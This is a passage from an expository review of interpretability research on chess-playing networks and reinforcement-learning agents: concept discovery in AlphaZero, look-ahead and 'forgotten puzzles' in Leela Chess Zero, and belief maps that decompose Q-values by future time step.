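The problem as printed has a trivial solution, v = 0. Every position then scores 0, so all the inequalities hold, and the norm is as small as possible. Neither the main text nor the appendix of Schut and colleagues' preprint explains how they avoid this solution. They must have added some condition, because they report nonzero vectors. A common remedy is to require the chosen line to score higher by at least a fixed margin wherever the two lines differ, for example v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ + 1.

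For example, suppose that the depth is 2 and only two neurons differ between the lines. The first neuron tracks the activity of White's pieces and is higher along the chosen line by 1 at the first step and 2 at the second. The second neuron tracks the weakness of Black's king and is higher by 2 and then 5. A weight of 1 on the first neuron alone satisfies both inequalities, as does a weight of 0.5 on the second alone. The optimisation selects the weight on the second neuron because it has the smaller norm.

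The method finds a sparse difference between a line that AlphaZero preferred and one that it didn't. The problem it solves doesn't include how the rest of the network uses either neuron, so it would return the same answer if AlphaZero's evaluation depended entirely on the activity of White's pieces. Showing that the difference is the reason for the preference requires other evidence.

### Filtering for concepts that can be taught

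To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues searched positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program prefer different moves. The versions differ by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one scores about 61% on average against the other. To choose which layers to search, they compared the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those for positions from grandmaster games. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw board inputs spanned nearly the same number for both, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans. Layer 23, the policy layer, showed a smaller difference in AlphaZero's favour, and they searched both layers for concepts.

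Each vector comes from its own optimisation problem, and many vectors describe only the position that produced them. The first filter keeps the vectors that another network can learn from. For each vector, the researchers search for prototypes, which are other positions where the chosen line scores higher than an inferior line at every depth. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agrees with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train the student on some of the prototypes to match the finished network's move probabilities, then measure how often the two agree on prototypes left out of training.

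This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. The journal article reports this figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't show how many vectors failed because the teaching had no effect. For the vectors that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a weak network can learn from a strong one in almost any position. These students improved much less, which supports the claim that the vectors select useful examples. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions. So part of what they learned was general chess skill, and the prototypes may be valuable partly because they are instructive positions of many kinds.

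The student is trained on chess positions and the finished network's move probabilities. The vector is used only to select those positions. It could do this well if activations along it happened to be higher in a certain family of positions, even if AlphaZero didn't use it to choose moves.

### Filtering for novelty

The second filter removes vectors that human games could have supplied. The researchers extract a set of basic directions from the activations for human games, uʰ, and another from those for AlphaZero's games, uᵃ. They then measure how closely a combination of k directions from each set can reproduce the vector. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

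novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where each sum runs over k directions and the minimum is over the weights β or γ. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reproduce the vector better. A vector passes only if its score is positive for every k that the researchers tried, and 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter failed. Together the two filters keep about 1 vector in 57.

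The score compares positions from human games with positions from AlphaZero's games, both as AlphaZero's network represents them. It doesn't quite compare what humans and AlphaZero know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely reach a position that calls for it. Schut and colleagues chose the measure because they see no objective way to judge novelty from a description. Any description in words will resemble existing ideas, and many new concepts will be related to familiar ones such as sacrificing material. Their method also produces no description, only a vector and a set of example positions.

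### A bishop that retreats to where it could have gone

In one example, White can bring a bishop into play on move 9. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle put the bishop on e3, a natural choice that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 (written 9.Bg5). Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This is the position that the grandmaster's move would have reached, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

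The extra move harms Black. Four moves after the move to g5, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, the queen is worth 9 points and the other two pieces are worth 6 together. White still stands better, because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same line would leave White in a lost position.

A list of static concepts for the position after 9.Bg5 would contain nothing unusual. The point of the move depends on Black's reply, White's retreat, and a sacrifice that works only because of that reply. The search tree contains this line and can also contain lines that begin with the grandmaster's move. Comparing them could show that the difference is the weakened king.

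Schut and colleagues identify the critical feature of the position in their remark about the missing pawn. It is a fact about chess that explains what the move achieves. To show that AlphaZero chose the move for this reason, they would have to remove the information about the weakened king from the network's activations along the line and see whether the program then plays 9.Be3.

The vector itself may not mean "weakened king" either. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which prepares to advance and sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king to open the position. The researchers say both puzzles involve a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common for AlphaZero.

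For more clues, they built a graph linking the discovered vectors to concepts that people had already named. This concept had positive links to "space", meaning room for White's pieces to move, and to "recapture". Both fit the puzzles, in which White expands or wins material back later. But the links depend partly on how often concepts occur together, so a concept linked to "space" may be a different one that often occurs with it.

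### What four grandmasters learned

The final stage tested whether people could learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. The test had three phases, each with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

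| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The journal article reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which fits 7 correct out of 16 (44%) but not the 7 out of 15 printed beside it. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, apparently counting the second-phase repeats, so each phase's score is based on 12 to 16 puzzles. Across all four players, correct answers rose from 25% to 47%.

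Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. Even if the eight gains and two losses were as similar in size as the totals allow, the standard error would be about 0.32, putting the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This calculation also treats the concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four of them.

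The article describes no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests, although the student networks were compared with a group that learned from random positions. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore come from practice with AlphaZero's style in general. The new puzzles may also have been easier, which matters with so few of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

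The grandmasters commented favourably, calling ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a move as useful but not natural. On the concept behind 9.Bg5, one player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. These results support the use of the lines as teaching material. They also suggest that the players found the ideas convincing, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. But a player could learn to find AlphaZero's moves from a true account of their purpose in chess even if the network had reached them in some other way.

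### How many vectors would do as well

Layer 19 has 16,384 neurons, so each vector found there has 16,384 entries. At depth 5, one inferior line supplies five inequalities. At depth 10, the printed formula compares the chosen line with inferior lines from six branching points, which gives at most 60 inequalities. A researcher could therefore change any solution along more than 16,300 independent directions without changing the score differences between the lines. Sparsity selects one of these solutions, but it does so by the size of the weights.

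Finding prototypes elsewhere is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a large enough collection of games would supply them even for a meaningless vector. If a random vector had an even chance of scoring higher at each depth, independently of the others, it would pass at all five depths in 1 position out of 32. Successive positions on a line have most of their pieces in common, so the depths aren't independent and the true share would be higher.

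Schut and colleagues address this by adding the later branches to shrink the set of solutions, which should reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts. The teaching test then discards vectors that don't generalise. It also addresses the point about random vectors, since the researchers state that teaching from a random vector would bring no improvement. If so, the vectors that pass the test group positions in a way that random vectors do not.

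A vector that just means "White is doing well" is harder to rule out than a random one. AlphaZero chooses the line it evaluates as better, so such a vector should satisfy most of the inequalities in most positions, but it would describe the choice without explaining it. The filters give some protection, because the vector's prototypes would include many ordinary positions in which even a fairly weak version of AlphaZero often finds the right move, and because human games should reproduce the direction well. But a narrower version, such as "White is doing well in closed positions with a blocked centre", might pass both filters.

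### The missing intervention

The best way to settle these doubts is to change the activations. Schut and colleagues did this in the amplification test mentioned earlier, but they report it only for strategic themes that people had already labelled, not for the discovered concepts, such as the one behind 9.Bg5.

The success with labelled themes supports the general approach, because it shows that vectors found by this kind of optimisation can influence AlphaZero's play. The researchers also say that the method finds good vectors for known concepts from little data. But more of a discovered vector's content may be accidental, because the method starts from one position and the lines that follow from it, without labels to show which positions have something in common. The labelled themes also can't substitute for the plans that the filters were designed to find, because the filters remove familiar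 concepts.

A researcher could test a discovered concept on prototypes that were not used to find it, by removing the vector's direction from layer 19 and checking whether AlphaZero stops choosing the moves that the concept is supposed to explain. Removing a random direction of the same size should have less effect, and AlphaZero should still play well in positions where the concept is absent. The researcher would have to remove the direction in every position that the search evaluates. If it were removed only in the starting position, unaltered activations from positions further along the line would still give the search information about the weakened king.

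The teaching test doesn't fill this gap, and it weakens the link to search further. The vectors come from differences between searched lines, but the student learns to copy the move probabilities that AlphaZero's policy network produces in a single pass, before any search. A student that improves has therefore learned which moves the trained network prefers without search in the selected positions. It may have learned that 9.Bg5 is a good move in such positions without learning the sacrifice that makes it good.

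Schut and colleagues set out to find knowledge that people can use, and they do not present their method as a complete account of AlphaZero's decisions. A concept that helps a grandmaster serves their purpose whatever its role in the network. They note that they searched only for sparse, linear vectors, so they may have missed concepts that the network encodes in other ways. They also looked for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several. In their review of related work, they list one known limit of concept-based explanations as the difficulty of causally linking concepts to a model's predictions.

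The researchers give no figure for the share of AlphaZero's moves that the discovered concepts explain, and their method would make one hard to calculate. The search for concepts starts from positions where two strong versions of the program disagree, which excludes the obvious moves that both versions agree on. Other researchers can't easily measure the share themselves because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. That obstacle doesn't apply to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

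## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead that is computed and sometimes overruled

Leela usually plays with the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but its policy network can also play alone, choosing a move in a single pass from input to output. A Lichess account that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network has no search tree when it plays this way, so if it looks several moves ahead, it has to do so within its activations.

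Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that Leela's network computes future moves when choosing its current one. The network might instead rely on rules of thumb about the present board, such as a general preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once. Either method could produce strong play, so the quality of the moves doesn't show which one the network uses.

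### A place for every square

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A language model has a separate set of activations for each word or word fragment, and Leela has one for each of the 64 squares through all 15 of its layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

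This layout helps researchers decide where to look. Schut and colleagues had to find a direction among thousands of AlphaZero's neurons without knowing what part of the board each one concerned. Jenner and colleagues could start from the guess that, since the output computes the present move from its two squares, the network might represent future moves on their squares as well.

In one of their puzzles, for example, White has a knight on f4 and a rook on d4, and Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. White moves the knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn, which opens the h-file in front of the king. The rook then moves along the fourth rank to h4, through the square the knight left, and gives checkmate. Chess players call this sequence of best moves for both sides the principal variation. The studies of Leela count each side's move separately,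 so the knight's move is the first, the capture the second and the rook's move the third.

The knight's move loses a piece, and only the third move justifies it. If the network looks ahead, something about h4 should therefore affect its choice of knight move.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. To remove the ones that rules of thumb can solve, they used a small Leela network with 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in the full network. They kept a puzzle only if the small network assigned no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves and the full network assigned at least 50% to each of them. The small network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

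The dataset therefore contains only puzzles that Leela solves. The researchers saw no reason to expect the network to represent the best line in a puzzle it gets wrong, and if it had looked ahead along some other line, they wouldn't have known which. They say they aren't claiming that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filters favour sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, as they do on g6 in the example, compared with 47% of the original collection.

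Patching needs a second board that differs from the first in one respect. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly affected how the small network rated that move. Of these, they used the one that altered the small network's move probabilities least.

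In the example, the altered board differs on h6. That square must be empty in the puzzle, since the rook gives check along the h-file, so the altered board has something there that shields the king. The knight, the rook and the pawn on h7 stay in place. The network's preference changes as a look-ahead account predicts, but the researchers selected altered boards for having this effect, so the informative result is where in the network the difference appears.

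### Replacing the activations on one square

The experiment runs the network on the puzzle and replaces one square's activations after one layer with those from the altered board. It then measures how far the log odds of the right move fall. The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the example, only h6 has a large effect in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers the effect shifts to h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers it shifts to g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

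The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. After layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest reduction in each puzzle averages 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. Using the largest reduction in each puzzle makes this a demanding comparison.

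The square of the opponent's reply shows no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

### From the third move back to the first

If the network computes at h4 that the rook gives mate, that information still has to reach g6, where the output can use it. Patching attention heads one at a time singled out L12H12, a head in layer 12. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target square (h4 in this example) to the first move's (g6).

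Setting that one weight to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero has a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position, so the intervention is very specific. But it leaves nearly 90% of the puzzles unexplained. In those, the effect is smaller than 1.5, and the network must either carry the information by other routes or depend on it less.

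Another experiment looked at what follows from the third move. Many heads link squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves, and by inspecting examples the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the 360. They then blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads that match the moving piece. In the mating puzzle, this would stop the rook heads from passing on what a rook on h4 attacks. The experiment used puzzles with longer lines, where the third move still has consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads of other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

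### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the third move's square matters, but they don't show that the network encodes the move itself. To test whether it does, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that compares the activations on the first move's target with those on every other square and picks the likeliest target for the third move. The probe has the same mathematical form as the weights of L12H12. On held-out puzzles, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same probe was right only 15% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe alone doesn't account for the higher accuracy.

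The figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and whose replies are nearly forced. All the effects are weaker when the first two moves land on different squares, and for L12H12 the pattern reverses, so that the 4,095 other weights matter more than the one. Jenner and colleagues don't describe the algorithm the network follows. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they can't say whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

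### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. He sorted the puzzles by the squares their moves land on, labeling each puzzle with one digit per move and using a new digit for each new square. The mating puzzle is labeled 112 because the knight and the pawn that captures it land on the same square and the rook lands on another.

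This sorting shows that L12H12 is more specialised than the averages suggest. It matters most in "112" puzzles, where the first and second moves share a square, especially those ending in checkmate. In puzzles where the second and third moves share a square, or where all three squares differ, no single head has a strong effect. Another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't end in mate.

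The fifth move's square affects the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, but the effect ranges from strong in 11223 puzzles to almost absent in 11233. Cruz proposes a rule that fits both the third and the fifth move. A future move affects the choice most when the two moves before it share a square and it lands on a different one, and least when it lands on the same square as the opponent's previous move. The seventh move follows the rule only loosely. The rule suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths, although Cruz lists types of puzzle in which L12H12 doesn't behave as expected.

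Patching has only a small effect at the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, and a probe does only slightly better there than on an untrained network. Cruz places this near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes also predict the opponent's second and fourth moves well, but patching their squares has no strong direct effect, so the network may not use this information.

To study alternatives, Cruz selected positions where the network gave substantial probability to two lines. He required at least 30% probability for each of two first moves, at least 70% for each move that followed, and four different squares for the solver's moves. Of more than 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers several lines.

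That seems right, but the result doesn't require the network to compare the two lines. The move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes one line look worse raises the probability of the other. The network could assess each line separately, with the two affecting each other only through the output probabilities. L12H12 seems to work this way, carrying information back along each line with little exchange between them.

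Cruz also says he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. His rule about shared squares fits both, since a mechanism that responds to the shape of an exchange could be either a general way of following captures or a store of familiar combinations.

He also noticed that when the principal variation led to checkmate but the network preferred another move, L12H12 still gave most weight to the squares of the mating line. The original selection of puzzles had hidden this behavior.

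### Reading a move out of each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) studied positions of this kind with the logit lens, a method that passes the activations of an intermediate layer through the network's own output stage. To read layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps between layers, and look at the resulting move probabilities. The method requires no additional training, whereas a trained decoder would learn to reproduce the final output and would therefore tend to hide any disagreement between the layers.

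These are the results for the mating puzzle, with the layers numbered from 0:

| After layer | Knight to g6 (correct) | Rook to c4 | Queen to g8 | Pawn to h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 40.0% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 1.9% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 14.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 17.7% |
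| 14 (output) | 70.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

An early layer favours a queen check, and the middle layers favour a rook move that attacks Black's queen. The sacrifice becomes the top move after layer 9, and its probability rises steeply up to layer 12. This fits the patching results, although the probability has already reached 35.3% after layer 11, before L12H12 can contribute. At layer 13 it falls, partly in favour of a quiet pawn move to the square the rook needs.

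An intermediate reading shows what the output stage would produce from activations it normally never receives directly, not a decision the network made. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had the layers play chess against each other. With each layer always playing its top move, ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The intermediate readings are meaningful enough to play by, but the middle layers play weakly, and their move rankings have little in common with the final ranking until around layer 12.

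### Solutions lost before the output

Once they could read the intermediate layers, the researchers looked for "forgotten puzzles", in which the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so in the forgotten puzzles it can carry out the winning line if someone else plays the first move.

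In one example, Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4. The probability of that move is 88.0% after layer 10 and 61.0% after layer 13, but only 12.1% in the output, behind two quieter rook moves at 40.4% and 23.0%. Leela also has a value head, a separate output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. It estimates that Black has a 97.9% chance of winning from the position after the sacrifice, but a 73.6% chance of losing from the position after the network's preferred move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the right move above the network's choice.

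Most of the lost solutions are aggressive. In 87.3% of the puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the solver's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. The right first move is a check in 76.9% of the puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, and the network replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%. 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, like the knight sacrifice.

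The filters account for some of this pattern, because they select for sacrifices whether or not the network solves the puzzle. A general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, collected without these filters, gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

It is also uncertain whether the intermediate layers had solved the puzzles. Early layers favour captures in general, and many solutions are captures, so the right move could rank first for that reason alone. In one forgotten puzzle, the correct queen sacrifice has a probability of 62.9% after layer 0, where the network has barely begun to combine information from different squares. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, much later than such a coincidence would suggest. Only the last feed-forward step, which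 processes each square separately, comes after that, so this step overturns the solution in most cases.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of experiment on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's target square mattered most in the middle layers and the first move's target square mattered most in the late layers. The effects were somewhat smaller, as one would expect when the right move's probability is already low and cannot fall much further. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, but probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

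Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, zeroing this weight had more effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the probability of the right move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore still raises the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to play it.

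The most direct test concerns puzzles in which patching reveals look-ahead and the right move ranks first at layer 13. In 29.9% of these, the move no longer ranked first after the single weight was cut, which is good evidence that look-ahead had put it there in those puzzles. In the other 70%, other heads may carry the same information, or the move may have ranked first for additional reasons. The claim that look-ahead works normally in forgotten puzzles is well supported for the whole set, but less so for any single puzzle.

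Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that the network gets wrong, but the best line is often present inside the network in those puzzles too. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to find the right one.

### A preference for safe moves

The researchers' explanation is that late layers add a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. To test it, they measured which concepts each layer's moves favour. They took the concepts from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores a position with handwritten formulas for things such as king safety. For a concept c and a layer ℓ, the concept preference is

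Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves m, π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to a move, s is the present position and s′ the position after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 7 − 6 = 1 point.

This measures which concepts a layer's moves promote, whereas a probe tests whether its activations encode them. Early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent and exposure of the opponent's king. Later layers give increasing weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. The concepts are static, and the formula applies them one move ahead, so just after the knight lands on g6, they reflect that a pawn can take it, but not the mate that follows.

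The shift could accompany the override without causing it, so the researchers also steered the network by changing its activations. They calculated which direction in a layer's activations most increases the full network's preference for a concept, averaged this direction over positions from ordinary play, and pushed the activations along it or against it. The best setting pushed layer 13's activations against the direction for reducing the opponent's threats, by half their typical size. This restored the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to find the direction or choose the strength of the push.

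As a baseline, the researchers tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength of each in the same way. Three of the four safety-related concepts substantially outperformed the random directions at every layer. Some concepts unrelated to safety also outperformed them, though less consistently.

On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering setting let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. In a stricter check, with the steering strength chosen on half of the puzzles and tested on the other half, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that puzzles are adversarial by construction, since the winning move so often goes against caution. Less caution would probably do more harm in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad.

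The results on the general set also complicate the explanation. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Combined with the other totals, these percentages imply that about 450 of the 1,140 unsolved puzzles were forgotten, and that about 45% of the newly solved ones had never been solved at any layer. Steering therefore does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps whenever the right move is a bold one. The results are still evidence that caution suppresses the right move in many forgotten puzzles, but the 71.7% can't be read as the share of them lost solely because of a safety preference.

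One limitation the paper lists is that it doesn't identify which parts of the network implement the safety preference. Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, but the causal experiments used only one network. The Stockfish concepts are proxies for what the network represents and may not match it.

### What the training asked for

The network's training target doesn't seem to explain its preference for the quiet move. Leela's policy network learns to predict how a search will divide its visits among the moves, rather than to solve puzzles, and such a search might also prefer the quiet move. To check, the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of cases. By the network's own training measure, the reading at layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5%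 of the puzzles.

If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solutions, but they most likely never did. The final layer learned to favor cautious moves from training on other positions, where it greatly improves play, as the jump in rating from 1670 to 2268 shows. It also favors cautious moves in rare positions that call for something else.

With enough search, the complete Leela program finds the solutions to forgotten puzzles. The search tries moves with a higher policy probability first, so it takes longer when the final layer has lowered the probability of the right move. Anyone explaining Leela's play therefore has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the complete program. For example, "It avoids the sacrifice out of caution" may be true of the network but false of the program.

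### Foreseeing a move and playing it

In the forgotten mates, the network does not play the sacrifice, but a researcher who examined only the look-ahead would find the mating square active, the link back to the first move in use and the later move readable by a probe. They would naturally conclude that the network plays the sacrifice because it foresees the mate. That explanation would describe much of the network's internal computation correctly but get its decision wrong. The error is easy to notice in these cases because anyone can see which move the network played.

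The final layer's role is harder to notice in solved puzzles, where the output agrees with the look-ahead. That layer raised the probability of the knight sacrifice from 33.2% after layer 13 to 70.7% in the output, although it overturns similar sacrifices in thousands of other puzzles. The explanation "It gives up the knight because it foresees the mate on h4" identifies one cause of the move, and the patching results support it. But it leaves out why the final layer raised the probability of this sacrifice rather than overturning it, and nobody has yet described the mechanism that determines this.

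## Value estimates split by future time step

Leela's value head estimates the chance of winning from a position, but not when or how the win would come. A Q-value leaves out the same information. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 8.1 now, a reward of 9 one step later and a reward of 10 two steps later all give a Q-value of 8.1, as does a 50% chance of 16.2 now. An agent that compares Q-values treats these futures as equally good, and a person who reads the number can't tell which one it represents.

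Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up or down. Flying down collects four coins worth 1 point each, one per step, while flying up reaches a chest worth 4 points on the fourth step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Splitting them by time step gives 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 for down and 0 + 0 + 0 + 3.26 for up. Both routes yield 4 points in total, and down has the higher Q-value only because its points come sooner.

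### Why Q-values don't determine the expected outcomes

Nobody can produce such a split from the two Q-values alone. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) makes this point about the future states an agent's estimate relies on, and sets aside how the network computes the estimate. Its theorem states that if a task has more than one optimal policy, no method can produce this kind of explanation once an agent has been trained in the usual way.

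The proof is a small counterexample. An agent starts in one state, moves to an upper or a lower state, and then chooses up or down once more before the episode ends. The environment is deterministic and rewards are undiscounted. From the upper state, up gives a reward of 2 and down gives 1. From the lower state, down gives 2 and up gives 1. Going up twice and going down twice are therefore both optimal, and both first moves have a Q-value of 2. Since the learning algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, the value of the starting state doesn't show which route the agent will follow.

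This example supports a narrower claim than the theorem states. It considers a single value, but someone who had the full table of Q-values and knew how the moves work could predict what follows each first move. After going up, the agent goes up again, because 2 is greater than 1. A task can also have several optimal policies that all lead through the same states, such as when two buttons do the same thing. The problem doesn't require a tie, though, because the futures worth 8.1 could belong to separate tasks, each with only one available action.

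Expected outcomes can't be recovered from Q-values without information about how the environment responds. This rules out one approach that Yau and colleagues consider, predicting an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

### Keeping a record during training

They address this by recording the expected outcomes while the agent learns. For each state s and action a, they keep a table H(s, a), called a belief map. Its entry for each state–action pair is the agent's estimate of the discounted number of times it will reach that pair after taking action a in state s. "Belief" here means only what the agent's learned estimates imply about the future.

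Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, where a* is the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning then updates the Q-value, and the new method updates the belief map in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and 1ₛₐ is a table with a 1 for the pair (s, a) and 0 everywhere else. The second line is the same as the first, except that 1ₛₐ, which records a visit to (s, a), replaces the reward.

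Yau and colleagues call the map consistent if multiplying each entry by the reward for its state-action pair and summing gives Q(s, a). They prove that this holds throughout training. Both tables start at zero, so the equality holds initially. If it holds before an update, multiplying the second line by the rewards turns 1ₛₐ into r and each H into the matching Q, which gives the first line. The proof requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state and action. In blackjack the reward also depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

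Because the map learns from the same experience as the Q-values, it also reproduces the agent's mistakes. In one comparison, the player's cards total 7 and the dealer shows a 5. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of past hands overestimated how often it would go bust after taking a card, which explains why it stuck too early. Simulating the same agent's play gave different results, because a simulation shows what would happen in the game.

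A map could pass the consistency check and still show the wrong route, because many tasks give no reward in most states, and a wrong count of visits to those states is multiplied by zero. In a table-based agent the matched updates protect against this, but Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for neural networks. The networks for H and Q start from different random weights, so the equality doesn't hold even at the beginning. They warn that the map could then misrepresent the agent's intention.

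A map with an entry for every state is practical only in small tasks. Yau and colleagues suggest recording human concepts instead, which would group states much as a state abstraction does. An explanation of a chess move could then mention that it later leads to a pinned piece. But the map adds up visits over the whole future, so it shows where the agent expects to go but not when. In their taxi task, the outward and return journeys overlap in the same picture.

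### Predicting the next N rewards

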